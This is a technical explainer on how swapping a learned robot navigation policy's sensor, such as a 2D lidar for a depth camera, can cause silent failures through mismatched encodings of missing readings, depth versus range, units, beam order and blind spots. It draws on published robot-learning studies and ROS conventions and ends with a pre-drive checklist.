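# Safety of learned robot navigation when the sensor changes

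## Learned navigation policies and the sensors they depend on

A navigation policy is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into motion. Several times a second, it receives an array of numbers from the sensors, along with the direction and distance of a goal, and returns a motion command, typically a forward speed and a turning rate. On most industrial robots, engineers write this part by hand. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the robot finds its position on a stored map, a global planner computes a route, and a local planner follows the route around obstacles. A learned policy replaces some or all of these stages with a neural network whose weights are set by training.

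A learned policy is harder to move to a new sensor than a hand-written planner. An engineer can inspect and re-tune the planner's named parameters, such as the clearance it keeps around obstacles. What a network has learned about its sensor, such as the mounting height, the number of beams, and the pattern a doorway makes in the data, is spread across its weights, so an engineer can't look it up.

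A warehouse robot might haul pallets between racks using a policy trained with a 2D lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in one horizontal plane. If the manufacturer discontinues the lidar, an engineer might replace it with a depth camera and leave the policy unchanged. The aisles, the racks and the people walking between them stay the same, but it is not obvious whether the robot is still safe to run, and its software may not indicate whether it is.

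### How training produces a policy

Robot learning distinguishes the state of the world from the robot's observation of it. The state, s, is the actual situation, including where the racks stand, where the robot is and how fast it is moving. The observation, o, is the array of numbers the policy receives. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) treat the sensor as a function from state to observation, written as a probability distribution, p(o | s), because sensors are noisy. The policy gets information about s only through o.

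There are two main ways to train a policy, and Finke, Martis and colleagues (2026) used both on one small wheeled robot in *Learning Vision-Based Omnidirectional Navigation*. They began with reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and a scoring rule rewards or penalises the results. Each observation contained 3,000 lidar distances, recent velocities and the position of the goal. The robot gained 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 50 for a collision. It also received smaller rewards for making progress and smaller penalties for coming within 0.7 m of an obstacle and for jerky commands. Proximal policy optimization adjusted the network's weights to increase the score. With 1,024 simulated robots running in parallel, training took about two hours, and the success rate peaked at 98.5%.

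The second policy was trained by imitation. Finke and colleagues let the lidar policy, the "teacher", drive in simulation and recorded 28,838 successful runs, storing the teacher's command and the images from four simulated depth cameras at every step. They then trained a "student" network to reproduce the teacher's command from the depth images by minimising the average squared difference between the two commands. The student never received a reward or a lidar reading. Imitation is also the main way to train robot arms. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) warns that demonstrated capability is not the same as reliability once conditions drift away from the training data.

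Many systems combine imitation learning with reinforcement learning. Abi Hana and colleagues tested a warehouse policy that first learns to imitate a conventional planner from camera images. Reinforcement learning then adds corrections for the particular robot.

Nearly all of this happens in simulation, where crashes do no damage, but the simulated sensor is only a model of the real one. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated depth cameras often leave out depth shadows and interference from ambient light, and the way lidar reflections vary with material and angle is hard to simulate. Some systems do not try to match the raw sensor data. In *NavRL++* (2026), the simulator supplies the policy's inputs directly during training, and on the real robot a separate perception module has to produce them from camera or lidar data. A policy can therefore face a sensor change when it is first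 deployed, even if no hardware has been replaced.

### What each sensor measures

A 2D lidar sweeps a laser beam around a horizontal plane and times the reflections. It measures distances accurately over a wide angle but cannot detect objects above or below that plane. When Finke and colleagues ran both of their policies on the real robot, the lidar teacher reached its goal in 37% of 30 runs and the depth-image student in 80%. Most of the teacher's failures were collisions with objects too low for the lidar to detect.

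A 3D lidar sends out many beams at different vertical angles. Software can arrange the measurements as a range image, in which each pixel holds the distance along one ray. *RangeNav* (2026) feeds such an image to a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The system works in the dark because lidar supplies its own light. The lidar also covers the full circle around the robot, so it detects openings and obstacles outside a forward camera's view.

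Depth cameras return a distance for every pixel. A stereo camera does this by comparing two images taken side by side. An object at depth Z appears shifted between them by d = fB/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. The shift shrinks with distance, so the same matching error causes a much larger depth error at 8 m than at 2 m, and a blank wall has no features to match. A time-of-flight camera sends out infrared light and measures how long it takes to return. Sunlight also contains infrared, and *Monocular Camera-based Complex Obstacle Avoidance via Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the depth from a combined colour-and-depth camera as almost invalid in sunlight.

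A colour camera measures brightness in three bands but does not measure distance. A second neural network can estimate depth from a single colour image, and the student policy used this monocular depth in the real world. Finke and colleagues first adapted the estimator to warehouses using 24,499 pairs of colour and time-of-flight images. The estimated distances still disagreed with the lidar, and the disagreement was larger for objects further away.

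The choice of sensor limits what a policy can learn, even if the sensor never changes. In *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic*, Wahid, Stone and colleagues (2020) trained a separate policy for each set of sensors to find household objects in simulated homes. The robot succeeded in 30% of runs with colour and depth cameras mounted at 0.88 m, and in 68% with a colour camera and a base-mounted lidar. The cameras had a blind spot directly in front of the wheels, and Wahid and colleagues suspect the robot did better with the lidar because it avoided more collisions.

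### The same scene, different observations

A sensor-modality shift is a change in p(o | s) between training and use. The scene is the same, but it now produces different numbers, because the sensor or the processing behind it differs. Aljalbout and colleagues measure the corresponding gap between simulation and reality, and their formula carries over to any pair of sensors:

G = E_s [ D( p_train(o | s) ‖ p_use(o | s) ) ]

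G is the average difference between the observations that the old and new sensors would produce in the same state, measured by some dissimilarity D and averaged over the states the robot meets. The survey distinguishes G from the performance gap, which is the change in how well the policy does its job. A large G need not hurt a policy that ignores the features that changed, but even a small G can be fatal if the change affects the few readings that distinguish an opening from a pallet.

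A new environment changes the states a robot encounters. If the lidar robot moves to a second warehouse with narrower aisles, the lidar still produces the same readings for a given aisle, but the robot meets aisles that were rare or absent in training. A broken sensor is more like a replaced sensor, since both change p(o | s). However, a broken sensor also departs from its own specification, so a self-test or a driver error can reveal the fault, whereas the warehouse robot's new depth camera works perfectly and passes every self-test. The engineer does know about the new camera in advance and has time to measure its effect, which isn't possible with a fault that develops unexpectedly.

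Finke and colleagues ran a nearly controlled test of such a shift, changing the simulated lidar while keeping the network's weights and 3,000-number input format the same. During training, the lidar traced its beams against enlarged obstacle shapes, so the scan closed off any gap too narrow for the robot. They later tested the network with ordinary shapes, which removed objects outside the scan plane from the readings. Success fell from 95% to 58% with 20 obstacles in the arena, and from 89.5% to 50% with 25.

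Abi Hana and colleagues trained one camera policy on simulated images of their test facility and another on the same images plus photorealistic copies. On a simulated obstacle course, the first policy succeeded in 72% of trials and the second in 71%. On the real course, with about 30 trials each, their success rates were 54.8% and 83.3%, a difference that the simulated test did not reveal.

### Four grades of change

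Sensor changes differ greatly in size, and it helps to sort them by how much of the measuring process stays the same.

1. Another unit of the same model, such as a spare lidar from the same box.
2. The same kind of sensor with another mounting or field of view, such as a camera moved 20 cm up the mast.
3. Another range sensor, with software that converts its output to the array the policy expects.
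4. Another physical quantity, such as colour images in place of distances.

Two sensors of the same model never give exactly the same measurements. In *Agreement Is Not Accuracy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) built six identical rigs, each with a camera and the same model of lidar, and estimated where each lidar sat relative to its camera. The average error along the camera's axis ranged from −11.56 mm to +2.30 mm across the units. They traced much of this to small errors in the angles of the lidar beams. Depth cameras can vary more. *Robust Intrinsic and Extrinsic Calibration of RGB-D Cameras* (2017) found different error trends in two Microsoft Kinects of the same type, with errors that grew faster than distance. *Intrinsic Calibration of Depth Cameras for Mobile Robots* (2019) reports that calibration cut the error on a mobile robot by up to 4 cm at a distance of 4 m. None of these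 papers tested a navigation policy. Errors of this size are probably harmless to a robot that keeps half a metre of clearance, but less so to one that passes through gaps with a few centimetres to spare.

Mounting and field of view matter much more. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, write that minor changes in a camera's height or pitch make existing policies unusable. Other measurements support this for only some policies. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CanonNav*, tilted the camera downwards in a simulated city and tested several policies over 20 m at a time. The success rate fell by 24.66 percentage points for one policy and 50.34 for another, but rose by 9.80 for a third. *Every Camera Grows Up* (2026) rendered the same 3D scenes from two camera heights and pitches and ran seven navigation policies on both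 versions. The change of viewpoint alone moved the end of the planned path by between 0.12 m and 1.18 m.

A wider field of view can also make a policy fail more often. The policy in *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026), which follows spoken-style route instructions, was trained on cameras with fields of view between 80 and 100 degrees. It succeeded in 62.7% of runs with its training camera, 44.7% with a 60-degree camera and 14.7% with a 120-degree one, even though it receives the camera's parameters as an input.

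The warehouse robot's new camera is a grade-three change, so how well the policy works depends on the converter. In the procedure Rehberg and Alexis describe, software turns each depth pixel into a point in space, using the camera's lens parameters and its position on the robot. It then computes each point's direction and distance from the robot's centre, sorts the points into angular bins, and keeps the nearest one in each bin. This can work if it is done well. *PathLift* (2026) tested an indoor robot with either stereo depth or lidar readings projected into the camera's frame, and the robot succeeded in 86.7% of runs with stereo and 80.0% with lidar. With only 30 runs each, the result is compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for lidar to a 25-point advantage for stereo. The projection also gave both sensors the same field of view, whereas the warehouse robot's lidar covered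 the full circle and its camera covers perhaps a quarter of it. The warehouse robot therefore faces a grade-two change as well as a grade-three one.

With a colour camera, the converter has to infer distances before it can arrange them like a lidar scan. *A Vision-based Irregular Obstacle Avoidance Framework via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) estimates depth from one colour image, deletes the pixels that show drivable ground, and takes local minima of what remains to form a row of "pseudo-laser" distances. Each entry is the estimated distance to the nearest thing, at any height, that the software did not classify as ground, whereas a lidar entry is the distance to whatever stands at scanner height. The pseudo-laser distance may well be more useful for avoiding obstacles, but a policy trained on real scans has not been trained on this kind of measurement.

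### Silent failure

Suppose the warehouse policy takes 360 distances as input, one per degree, and the engineer first tries passing it the raw depth image, which is 640 by 480 pixels. The network's layers have fixed sizes, so the multiplication fails and the program stops with an error message. The robot stays where it is, which is inconvenient but safe.

The second attempt includes a converter that outputs 360 distances. About 90 of them are real measurements. The other 270 point in directions the camera does not cover, so the converter has to fill them in, perhaps with the sensor's maximum range (conventions for missing readings vary between devices). The array has the right shape and every value is valid, so the policy runs, but it may steer the robot into the rack beside it because maximum range meant open floor in training. Its command will also look normal. The networks of Finke and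 colleagues, for instance, squeeze every output into the interval from −1 to 1 before scaling it to a speed, so even a nonsensical input yields a permissible velocity.

A silent failure is unsafe behaviour with no sign of a problem from the software, a monitor or the policy's own outputs. It can happen only when the input passes the format checks, the policy has no way to withhold a command, the command is within the robot's limits, and any monitor either misses the change or relies on the same wrong readings. If a converter puts the new sensor's readings into the expected format, they pass the format checks by design. Most policies already have no way to withhold a command and keep their commands within the robot's limits before the sensor changes.

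*Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review by Or (2026), gives a formal definition. A runtime check approves or rejects each proposed action, and a silent failure occurs when it approves an action that is unsafe in the true state of the world or that the evidence was too weak to justify. This definition is broader than the informal one because it includes poorly justified actions that turn out to be safe. It applies only to robots that have such a check, and many robots send every command straight to the motors. The review argues for building these checks, and it appeared under the name of STATE16, a company its author founded and leads as chief executive. The mechanisms it lists include sensor drift, occlusion and distribution shift, and a deliberate sensor swap can produce the last two on the same day.

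The review's own example is a warehouse robot, and the arithmetic shows how little room there is. The distance needed to stop is

d_stop = vτ + v²/(2a) + margin

where v is the speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, and a the deceleration. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. If an obstruction leaves only 0.8 m that the sensors can vouch for, the robot should already be slowing down. A converter that reports 5 m of free floor in that direction removes any reason to.

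A changed sensor can also make a robot freeze. If the converter fills the uncovered directions with zeros, the scan shows walls touching the robot on three sides, and the robot may not move. People notice this failure because the delivery doesn't arrive or the run times out. If the robot drives on instead, nobody notices a problem until it hits something, and a success rate can hide even that. On the real obstacle course of Abi Hana and colleagues, the policy trained on plain simulated images reached the goal in 54.8% of trials and never hit anything, so its failures came from getting stuck. The policy with photorealistic training reached the goal in 83.3% of trials, so it would look better on success rate alone, but it averaged 0.24 collisions per trial. That average is too high to match the 16.7% failure rate if every collision ended a trial as a failure, as it was supposed to, but this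 policy clearly collided more than the other.

In those trials, a safety laser scanner halted the robot whenever something came too close. It triggered 4.41 stops per trial for the more successful policy, 1.70 for the more cautious one, and 20.6 for a third policy that had never trained on that building. Each stop revealed a possible failure that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. If the lidar that the engineer removed from the warehouse robot also triggered its protective stops, the robot has lost that protection as well as its old view of the aisle.

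## How two sensors encode distance and missing readings

An engineer can find some of the worst problems with a new sensor while the robot is parked. The old and new sensors each output an array of distances, and both arrays must use the same unit, the same direction for each entry, and the same value for a missing reading. Missing readings deserve most of the attention because a common way of filling them in removes nearby obstacles from the data.

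### Three reasons for a missing distance

Many robots run on ROS, the Robot Operating System, which is open-source software that passes sensor data between programs. One of its numbered convention documents, REP 117 (Open Robotics' *Informational Distance Measurements*), distinguishes three situations in which a sensor has no usable distance. The driver should report minus infinity (−Inf) if an object is too close to measure, NaN ("not a number") if the measurement failed, and plus infinity (+Inf) if nothing came back and there is probably no object within range. All three are standard floating-point values, so they fit in the same array as ordinary distances.

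Earlier drivers commonly reported a beam that detected nothing as exactly the maximum range, and an obstructed beam as the minimum range or less. Programmers often marked an invalid beam as maximum range plus one. Open Robotics objected that a reading of exactly the maximum range could mean either an object at that distance or no object. Recorded data still contains the old codes, so an 11 m entry from a 10 m scanner can be mistaken for a measurement. For a while, drivers had a setting that kept the old codes, but ROS later removed it, so a software update alone could change the readings a policy received.

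REP 118, Open Robotics' *Depth Images*, covers depth cameras. Its standard format stores depth in metres as floating-point numbers, with the same three special values. A driver may instead publish 16-bit whole numbers in millimetres, where 0 marks an invalid pixel. Whole numbers can't represent infinity, so a box against the lens and a blank wall across the room can both be recorded as 0. Converting the image to floating point turns each 0 into NaN but can't recover why the pixel was invalid.

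NaN also passes some range checks, because every less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false. A check that accepts only readings between the minimum and maximum rejects NaN, but a check that rejects only readings below the minimum or above the maximum lets it through. In a neural network, one NaN input can spread through the first layer to the motion command. The documentation for Stable-Baselines3, a reinforcement-learning library, warns that most invalid operations pass such values on without an error. The software therefore has to replace NaN with an ordinary number before the policy runs.

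### How missing becomes far

In *Filtering laser scan data*, a question on a ROS help forum, musiqsoulchild (2015) asked how to remove NaN from a laser scan. Seven years later, vbs posted a one-line answer that sets every NaN to the maximum range. fandrade objected that NaN might also mean an obstacle too close to measure. vbs replied that the substitution was safe on their robot because its beams were so dense that neighbouring ones would detect any object that came too close. That reasoning is fair for small obstacles and a dense scan, but fandrade was training a network by reinforcement learning on only five beams and had found no good value to substitute.

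Some programs make the same substitution internally. *LaserScan gives nan data to close round or sharp cornered objects* (Yokai-, 2021) describes a simulated robot whose map showed open space where a round object stood about a metre away. Yokai- had expected NaN only for distances above 10 m. Another user explained that lidars usually return 0 or NaN for objects closer than their minimum range, and that the mapping program, gmapping, treats NaN as no obstacle out to maximum range.

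Converters between sensor formats add their own conventions. One ROS package flattens a 3D point cloud into a 2D scan. Its source code first sets every beam to +Inf, or to maximum range plus one if the user turns infinities off. A beam keeps that value unless a point falls in its direction. The ROS documentation describes this value as "no obstacle", but beams outside the camera's view get it too. On the warehouse robot, that would be about 270 of the 360 beams.

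The ROS converter from depth images to laser scans starts with NaN instead. In *Bugfix/fix 61*, a proposed change to that converter, a contributor wanted +Inf because old obstacles were not clearing from a navigation map. A maintainer was reluctant because the package had published NaN since 2012. The contributor then checked several lidar drivers and found that those for Slamtec, LightWare, Velodyne and RoboSense used infinity, while Hokuyo's used NaN. Replacing one lidar with another can therefore change the value reported for an empty beam, even if both measure distance equally well.

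Deleting the missing values isn't safe either. *Building a Basic LaserScan Subscriber Node*, a teaching example, notes that infinity can mean too far or too near. Its program removes those readings from a 40-beam arc in front of the robot and averages the rest. If a post closer than the minimum range blocks ten beams and the other thirty reach a wall 3 m away, the program reports 3 m.

### An object 0.4 m away

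Suppose the warehouse robot's new camera is an Intel RealSense D415, a stereo camera. Intel's *BKM For Tuning D435 and D415 Cameras Webinar Rev3* gives its minimum distance as 45 cm at a resolution of 1280 by 720. The limit arises because the matching software only searches for shifts between the two images, d = fB/Z, up to some largest value, d_max. The nearest measurable depth is therefore

Z_min = fB / d_max

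A box stands 0.4 m in front of the robot, which is moving at 0.5 m/s and computes a new command ten times a second. For simplicity, the camera is flush with the front bumper.

1. The camera can't match the box between its two images and writes 0 for those pixels.
2. The conversion to metres turns each 0 into NaN.
3. A clean-up line replaces NaN with 10 m, the maximum range of the old lidar.
4. The policy receives 10 m of free floor ahead and keeps its speed.
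5. The robot touches the box after 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 s, or eight control steps.

With a delay of 0.25 s and braking at 1.6 m/s², the robot needs about 0.20 m to stop from this speed. A correct reading at any point in the first 0.39 s would have prevented the contact. More closely spaced beams would not have helped, because a box 0.6 m wide spans 74 degrees at this distance, so the readings from neighbouring beams are missing too.

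The engineer could pass the 0 through unchanged. The policy then treats the 0 as a surface touching the lens, and the robot stops. Stopping is right for the box, but the camera also outputs 0 for a blank wall it can't match, so the robot will stop there too. Somebody will be asked to get it moving again, and replacing zeros with the maximum range is a quick way to do that.

*Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* (2026) tested several ways of handling holes, or missing depth readings, on robot arms. Leaving holes as zeros and marking them as valid turned a sixth of the wrist camera's image into a surface at zero distance. The policies used this depth but gained no significant benefit from it, and one of the three did 5.1 percentage points worse (p = 0.054). Filling each hole from the nearest valid pixel and marking it as valid gave benefits of 7.1 to 10.6 points, significant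 before correction for multiple comparisons. For drones, *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) reports that filling in invalid depth during training and testing can narrow the gap between simulation and reality.

Filling in missing pixels from their surroundings works for a few scattered gaps on a wall, but poorly for the box. The nearest valid pixels may belong to the aisle behind it, and the filled image would then show an open aisle.

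A different camera or resolution may be a better fix. Intel lists the D435's minimum distance as 17 cm at 848 by 480, so it would measure the box. The minimum distance also scales with resolution, so running the D415 at 640 by 360 should lower it to about 22 cm, with less precise depth. Shrinking a full-resolution image in software leaves the minimum at 45 cm, so two images of the same size could differ in whether they measure the box.

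### What training teaches about missing readings

Some policies learn during training that a missing reading looks far away. Rudin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Parkour in the wild*, trained a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to climb and jump over obstacles using four depth cameras. They degraded the simulated images in five steps:

1. They limited depth to 2 m and also set every pixel nearer than 0.15 m to 2 m.
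2. They emptied pixels around the edges of objects or shuffled them with their neighbours.
3. They set patches of the image to maximum depth, using slowly changing noise so that the holes persisted from frame to frame.
4. They removed between one and five columns on the left of the image.
5. They blurred the result.

The real cameras lose data around edges, on some surfaces, close to the lens and along one side of the image. Rudin and colleagues considered it impractical to simulate the stereo matching that causes these losses. Instead, they imitated the losses in simulation and applied the same clipping and blur to both simulated and real images so that the two would match.

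A policy trained on such images has received 2 m values both for open space and for obstacles the camera missed. It can tell these cases apart only through other inputs or memory, and this network had a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next. Rudin and colleagues let the real robot walk slowly up to a box until the box was too close for the camera. The robot climbed the box if they commanded it forward immediately, but hit it if they let the robot stand for a few seconds first. They attribute this to the memory fading as it updates at every step. The robot also sometimes bumped into a table before crouching under it, apparently using contact to detect what the cameras had missed. Detecting obstacles this way may be acceptable on rubble, but not around people.

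The warehouse policy is worse off because its lidar training included no examples of the gaps in camera data. In training, a maximum-range reading meant open floor, but with the camera it can also mean a box against the lens.

A missing reading can also be encoded as a near one. In *Now You See That*, Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot on simulated stereo images in which failed pixels are set to 0. A later step clips all depths to between 0.3 and 2.0 m, so a failed pixel ends up at about 0.3 m. The robot succeeded in 88 of 90 real trials on stairs, platforms and gaps. When Sun and colleagues left the simulated matching failures out of training, success in their simulated benchmark with realistic depth fell from 98.9% to 90.4%.

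Two other humanoid systems treat missing readings as far away. *P-BFM* (2026) replaces invalid depth readings on the real robot with its maximum depth of 2.5 m, to match training. *HIGenNTO* (2026) scales its images so that −0.5 means near and +0.5 means far or missing.

| System | Value for a missing pixel | The same value also means |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | 2 m | nothing within 2 m |
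| *P-BFM* | 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 2.5 m or more |
| *HIGenNTO* | +0.5 on a scale from −0.5 to +0.5 | far |
| Sun and colleagues | about 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.3 m or less |

These encodings work because each policy is used with the same encoding it was trained on. Mixing them is dangerous, and checking the range of values won't catch the mistake, because *P-BFM* and the policy of Sun and colleagues both accept 0 and 1 as inputs, but with opposite meanings for a missing pixel. Some policies avoid the problem by taking a validity mask as an extra input, but they have to be trained with one.

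### Range and depth

A lidar reports range, the distance along the beam. Depth cameras normally report depth, the distance along the camera's optical axis. For a point at an angle α from that axis, with range r and depth Z,

r = Z / cos α

Depth and range are equal straight ahead and differ more towards the edges of the image. At 45 degrees, the edge of a camera with a 90-degree field of view, the ratio of range to depth, 1 / cos α, is 1.41. A policy trained on depth but given range therefore reads an obstacle there as 41% too far away, and one trained on range but given depth reads it as 29% too near, since cos 45° is 0.71.

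A robot in the middle of a 2 m aisle has a rack 1 m to each side. At 45 degrees from straight ahead, the rack has a depth of 1.0 m and a range of 1.41 m. If a lidar-trained policy receives the depth, the rack appears to be 0.71 m to the side and the aisle about 1.4 m wide, so the robot may not enter. If a policy trained on depth receives the range, the aisle appears 2.8 m wide, and the robot may clip a rack while turning. Testing with a box directly in front of the camera won't reveal either error, because depth and range are equal there.

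This mistake occurs in published systems. *SPARK* (2026) gives a simulated drone a memory of the objects it has seen. The simulator stores range for each pixel, but the software treats it as depth. As a result, objects are placed about 6% too far away 20 degrees off the axis and up to 41% too far away at the left and right edges of the image. *SPARK* discloses the error but leaves it in all its comparisons. That is tolerable for a study of memory but would not be for a robot steering between racks.

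The word "depth" does not reliably show which quantity a program delivers. Isaac Lab's *Camera*, the documentation for a widely used robot simulator, lists separate outputs for distance to the camera (range) and distance to the image plane, and uses "depth" as an alias for the second. ROS's *Nodes and Components* lists separate programs for "radial" depth images, which hold ranges. *Terrain Consistent Reference-Guided RL for Humanoid Navigation Autonomy* (2026) avoids the mismatch by reporting its simulated rays as depth, to match the robot's real camera.

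To convert between them, software needs the angle of each pixel. For a pixel at (u, v), with the image centre at (c_x, c_y) and a focal length of f pixels,

r = Z √(1 + ((u − c_x)/f)² + ((v − c_y)/f)²)

This assumes square pixels and an image already corrected for lens distortion. Using the old camera's f with the new camera's image brings back an error that grows towards the edges.

### Units, clipping and beam order

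A 16-bit depth image stores distances in millimetres, whereas most ROS software takes distances in metres. If an engineer forgets the conversion, an obstacle at 1.5 m arrives as 1,500. A policy that clips its input at 10 m then receives 10, as it does for everything more than a centimetre away. Clipping hides the mistake by replacing an absurd number with a plausible one. If the engineer instead divides by 1,000 twice, every obstacle appears to touch the robot.

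Some depth images have no unit. NVIDIA documents a renderer output that runs from 1 at the near limit to 0 at the far limit, the reverse of most scales. It also lists a known fault that makes one programming interface return all zeros for this output, so the faulty image looks the same as an image of an empty scene.

The sensor's maximum distance also matters, because policies often receive distances divided by it. If the old lidar reached 10 m, the policy received 0.2 for an obstacle 2 m away. If the new camera's limit is 4 m, dividing by that limit gives 0.5, which the policy learned to treat as 5 m. In the Isaac Lab simulator, distances beyond the limit can become the limit itself, zero or infinity (*Source code for isaaclab.sensors.camera.camera_cfg*). If they become zero, open space in training has the same value as a failed pixel on a real 16-bit camera.

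The order of the beams can differ even between a simulated lidar and the real one on the same type of robot. *Simulated TurtleBot3 LIDAR vs real robot LIDAR*, a post on a robotics course forum, describes a simulated scan with 360 entries, the first pointing forwards, and a real scan with 720 entries in which entry 360 points forwards. Keeping every second beam gives an array of the right length, but its first entry points backwards, so the robot avoids obstacles behind it and drives into those in front. The index should come from the angles supplied with each scan:

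index = (θ − θ_min) / Δθ

where θ is the wanted direction, θ_min the angle of the first beam and Δθ the spacing. With the angles in the post's own test code, straight ahead falls between entries 358 and 359.

### Resampling and delay

Camera images usually have far more pixels than a policy has inputs, so software has to shrink them. Averaging is risky around missing pixels. If two pixels in a block of four read 1 m and the other two are missing, the average is 0.5 m when the missing pixels are set to zero and 5.5 m when they are set to a maximum of 10 m. *Terrain Consistent Reference-Guided RL for Humanoid Navigation Autonomy* averages only the valid pixels, which would give 1 m in this example. Even then, averaging a post at 1 m with a wall at 5 m can produce a surface at 3 m, where there is nothing.

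*P-BFM* instead takes each input from the pixel nearest its sampling point. This never creates a distance that wasn't in the image, but the network receives only 576 values from 129,600 pixels, so the samples can miss a thin pole. Keeping the smallest distance in each block preserves the pole, provided the software first removes the zeros that mark failed pixels. Otherwise, a single failed pixel would look like an obstacle touching the robot.

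A correctly formatted array can still contain old data. On the ANYmal, the policy ran at 50 Hz while its depth images updated at 15 Hz, so it used the same image for three or four steps. Rudin and colleagues varied each camera's delay at random during training so they could use the latest image from each camera without synchronising the cameras. Sun and colleagues trained with delays of two to four frames. A policy without such training may respond badly to a slower sensor. At 1.2 m/s, an extra 0.1 s of delay adds 12 cm to the stopping distance. If the robot is also turning at 1 radian per second, the same delay makes an obstacle 3 m away appear about 30 cm to one side of its true position.

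### Checks before the first drive

The engineer should disable the motors and record the array exactly as it enters the policy, after all conversion and scaling. Checking the picture in the camera maker's viewer would miss most of these errors, because they happen later in processing.

- Search the software for every line that replaces NaN, infinity or zero, and every line that clips a distance. Compare each with the processing used in training.
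- Hold a board inside the new sensor's minimum distance. If the readings jump to far, don't drive.
- Cover the sensor, point it at a blank wall and point it down an empty aisle. Note the value each produces, and the value for directions outside the field of view.
- Measure two distances with a tape to check the unit and the scale.
- Stand a wide, flat, textured board square to the camera. Depth stays constant across it; range grows towards the edges.
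- Put one box in front, then to the left, then to the right, and see which entries change.
- Hold up the thinnest obstacle the robot must avoid, and check that it survives resampling.
- Move an object suddenly and time how long the policy's input takes to change.

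## Obstacles that one sensor sees and another misses

An array can pass every check on the parked robot and still leave out an obstacle in the robot's path. When a lidar beam passes over a low box, the lidar measures the distance to the wall behind it. That distance is accurate, in the right unit and in the right place in the array. No converter can restore the box, because the lidar never measured it.

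The table lists the common cases. Its last column assumes a policy that slows down for near readings and drives towards far ones.

| Situation | Sensor affected | What the policy receives | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low box, overhang or drop-off | 2D lidar | distance to whatever stands behind | drives on |
| Object beside or behind the robot | forward camera | a fill value, or no entry at all | turns or reverses into it |
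| Object inside the minimum range | depth cameras, many lidars | missing reading | drives on if the software fills it as far, stops if near |
| Thin pole or bar | lidar with widely spaced beams | distance to the background | drives on |
| Glass | lidar, depth cameras | distance to something behind the pane, or a missing reading | drives on |
| Mirror | lidar | distance to a reflected object | drives on, or stops for a phantom |
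| Sunlight | time-of-flight camera | missing reading | depends on the fill value |
| Darkness | colour camera | a nearly black image, or depth guessed from one | unpredictable |
| Fog, smoke or dust | lidar | a false near point, or a missing reading | stops, or drives on |
| Wrong scale | depth estimated from colour | a plausible but wrong distance | drives on if too far, stops if too near |

### Above and below the scan plane

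*Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (Thakur, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares the distances to four objects measured by a 2D lidar and a depth camera on the same wheeled robot. The lidar missed a bottle and two boxes, which the camera measured at between 0.93 and 0.97 m away. The lidar detected part of a chair at 0.88 m, while the camera measured the chair at 0.75 m. The readings probably differed because some of the chair stuck out above or below the lidar's beam.

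A horizontal scan also doesn't detect downward steps. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, warn that the lidar on their wheelchair prototype can't detect drop-offs or overhangs, so its obstacle map doesn't guarantee clearance. At the edge of a loading dock, the warehouse robot's old lidar would have measured the distance to the far side of the yard and missed the drop.

Finke and colleagues measured what the single scan plane costs a learned policy by giving ordinary scans to the lidar policy they had trained on enlarged obstacle shapes. Their success rates in simulation also cover the depth-image student, which faced only ordinary shapes:

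| Obstacles | Lidar policy, enlarged shapes | Lidar policy, ordinary shapes | Depth-image student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 89% | 96.5% |
| 15 | 93% | 73.5% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 95% | 58% | 92% |
| 25 | 89.5% | 50% | 82% |

The two lidar columns differ only in their observations. The performance loss from this change rises from 10.5 percentage points with 10 obstacles to 39.5 with 25. Finke and colleagues attribute this to objects that the scan plane misses, but ordinary shapes also reopen gaps that are too narrow for the robot, and no test separated the two effects.

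On the real robot, which carried its lidar on top, the lidar policy succeeded in 4, 3 and 4 of 10 runs to each of three endpoints, or 37% overall. The student succeeded in 8, 6 and 10, or 80%. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 21 to 66 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but each policy's 30 runs covered only three routes through one 8 m by 8 m arena. A motion-capture system gave both policies the exact position of the goal, so poor localisation can't explain the difference.

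Finke and colleagues describe perception as the only variable in this comparison, but the policies also differ in their networks and training. The student trained on depth images with added noise that imitated a depth estimator's errors, so its real inputs resembled its training inputs. The lidar policy trained on enlarged shapes that no real lidar can measure. Testing a lidar policy trained on ordinary scans would have shown how much of the gap came from this mismatch. The scan plane must still account for a good part of the gap, since most of the lidar policy's failures were collisions with low objects, and the lidar can't detect a box below its scan plane however the policy is trained.

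The student had trouble too, weaving on its way to the goal. Finke and colleagues attribute the weaving to processing delay, errors in the estimated depth and an imperfect model of the robot's motion.

### Beside and behind the robot

The student's four cameras covered 360 degrees. The warehouse robot has one forward-facing camera, so it would start seeing low boxes but stop seeing obstacles to its sides and rear.

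*RangeNav* compares two simulated policies, one using a lidar with 32 beams at different heights and a full circle of view, and the other using a forward depth camera. Each policy attempted 1,024 runs in each of ten environments. The camera policy did better on stairs (95.70% against 94.34%), among pillars (99.02% against 98.54%) and in a cluttered scene called AbandonedCable (88.57% against 81.45%), where many obstacles are lower than the sensor and the lidar's beams are sparse.

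The lidar policy did better in the other seven environments: mazes, pits, three realistic outdoor and urban scenes, a test with moving pedestrians, and a test beside walls. Its largest lead came when the robot started about 0.10 m from a wall, where it succeeded in 88.87% of runs, compared with 79.98% for the camera policy. A robot turning that close to a wall can hit something outside its forward camera's view. With 13 moving pedestrians, the lead was only 79.49% to 77.64%.

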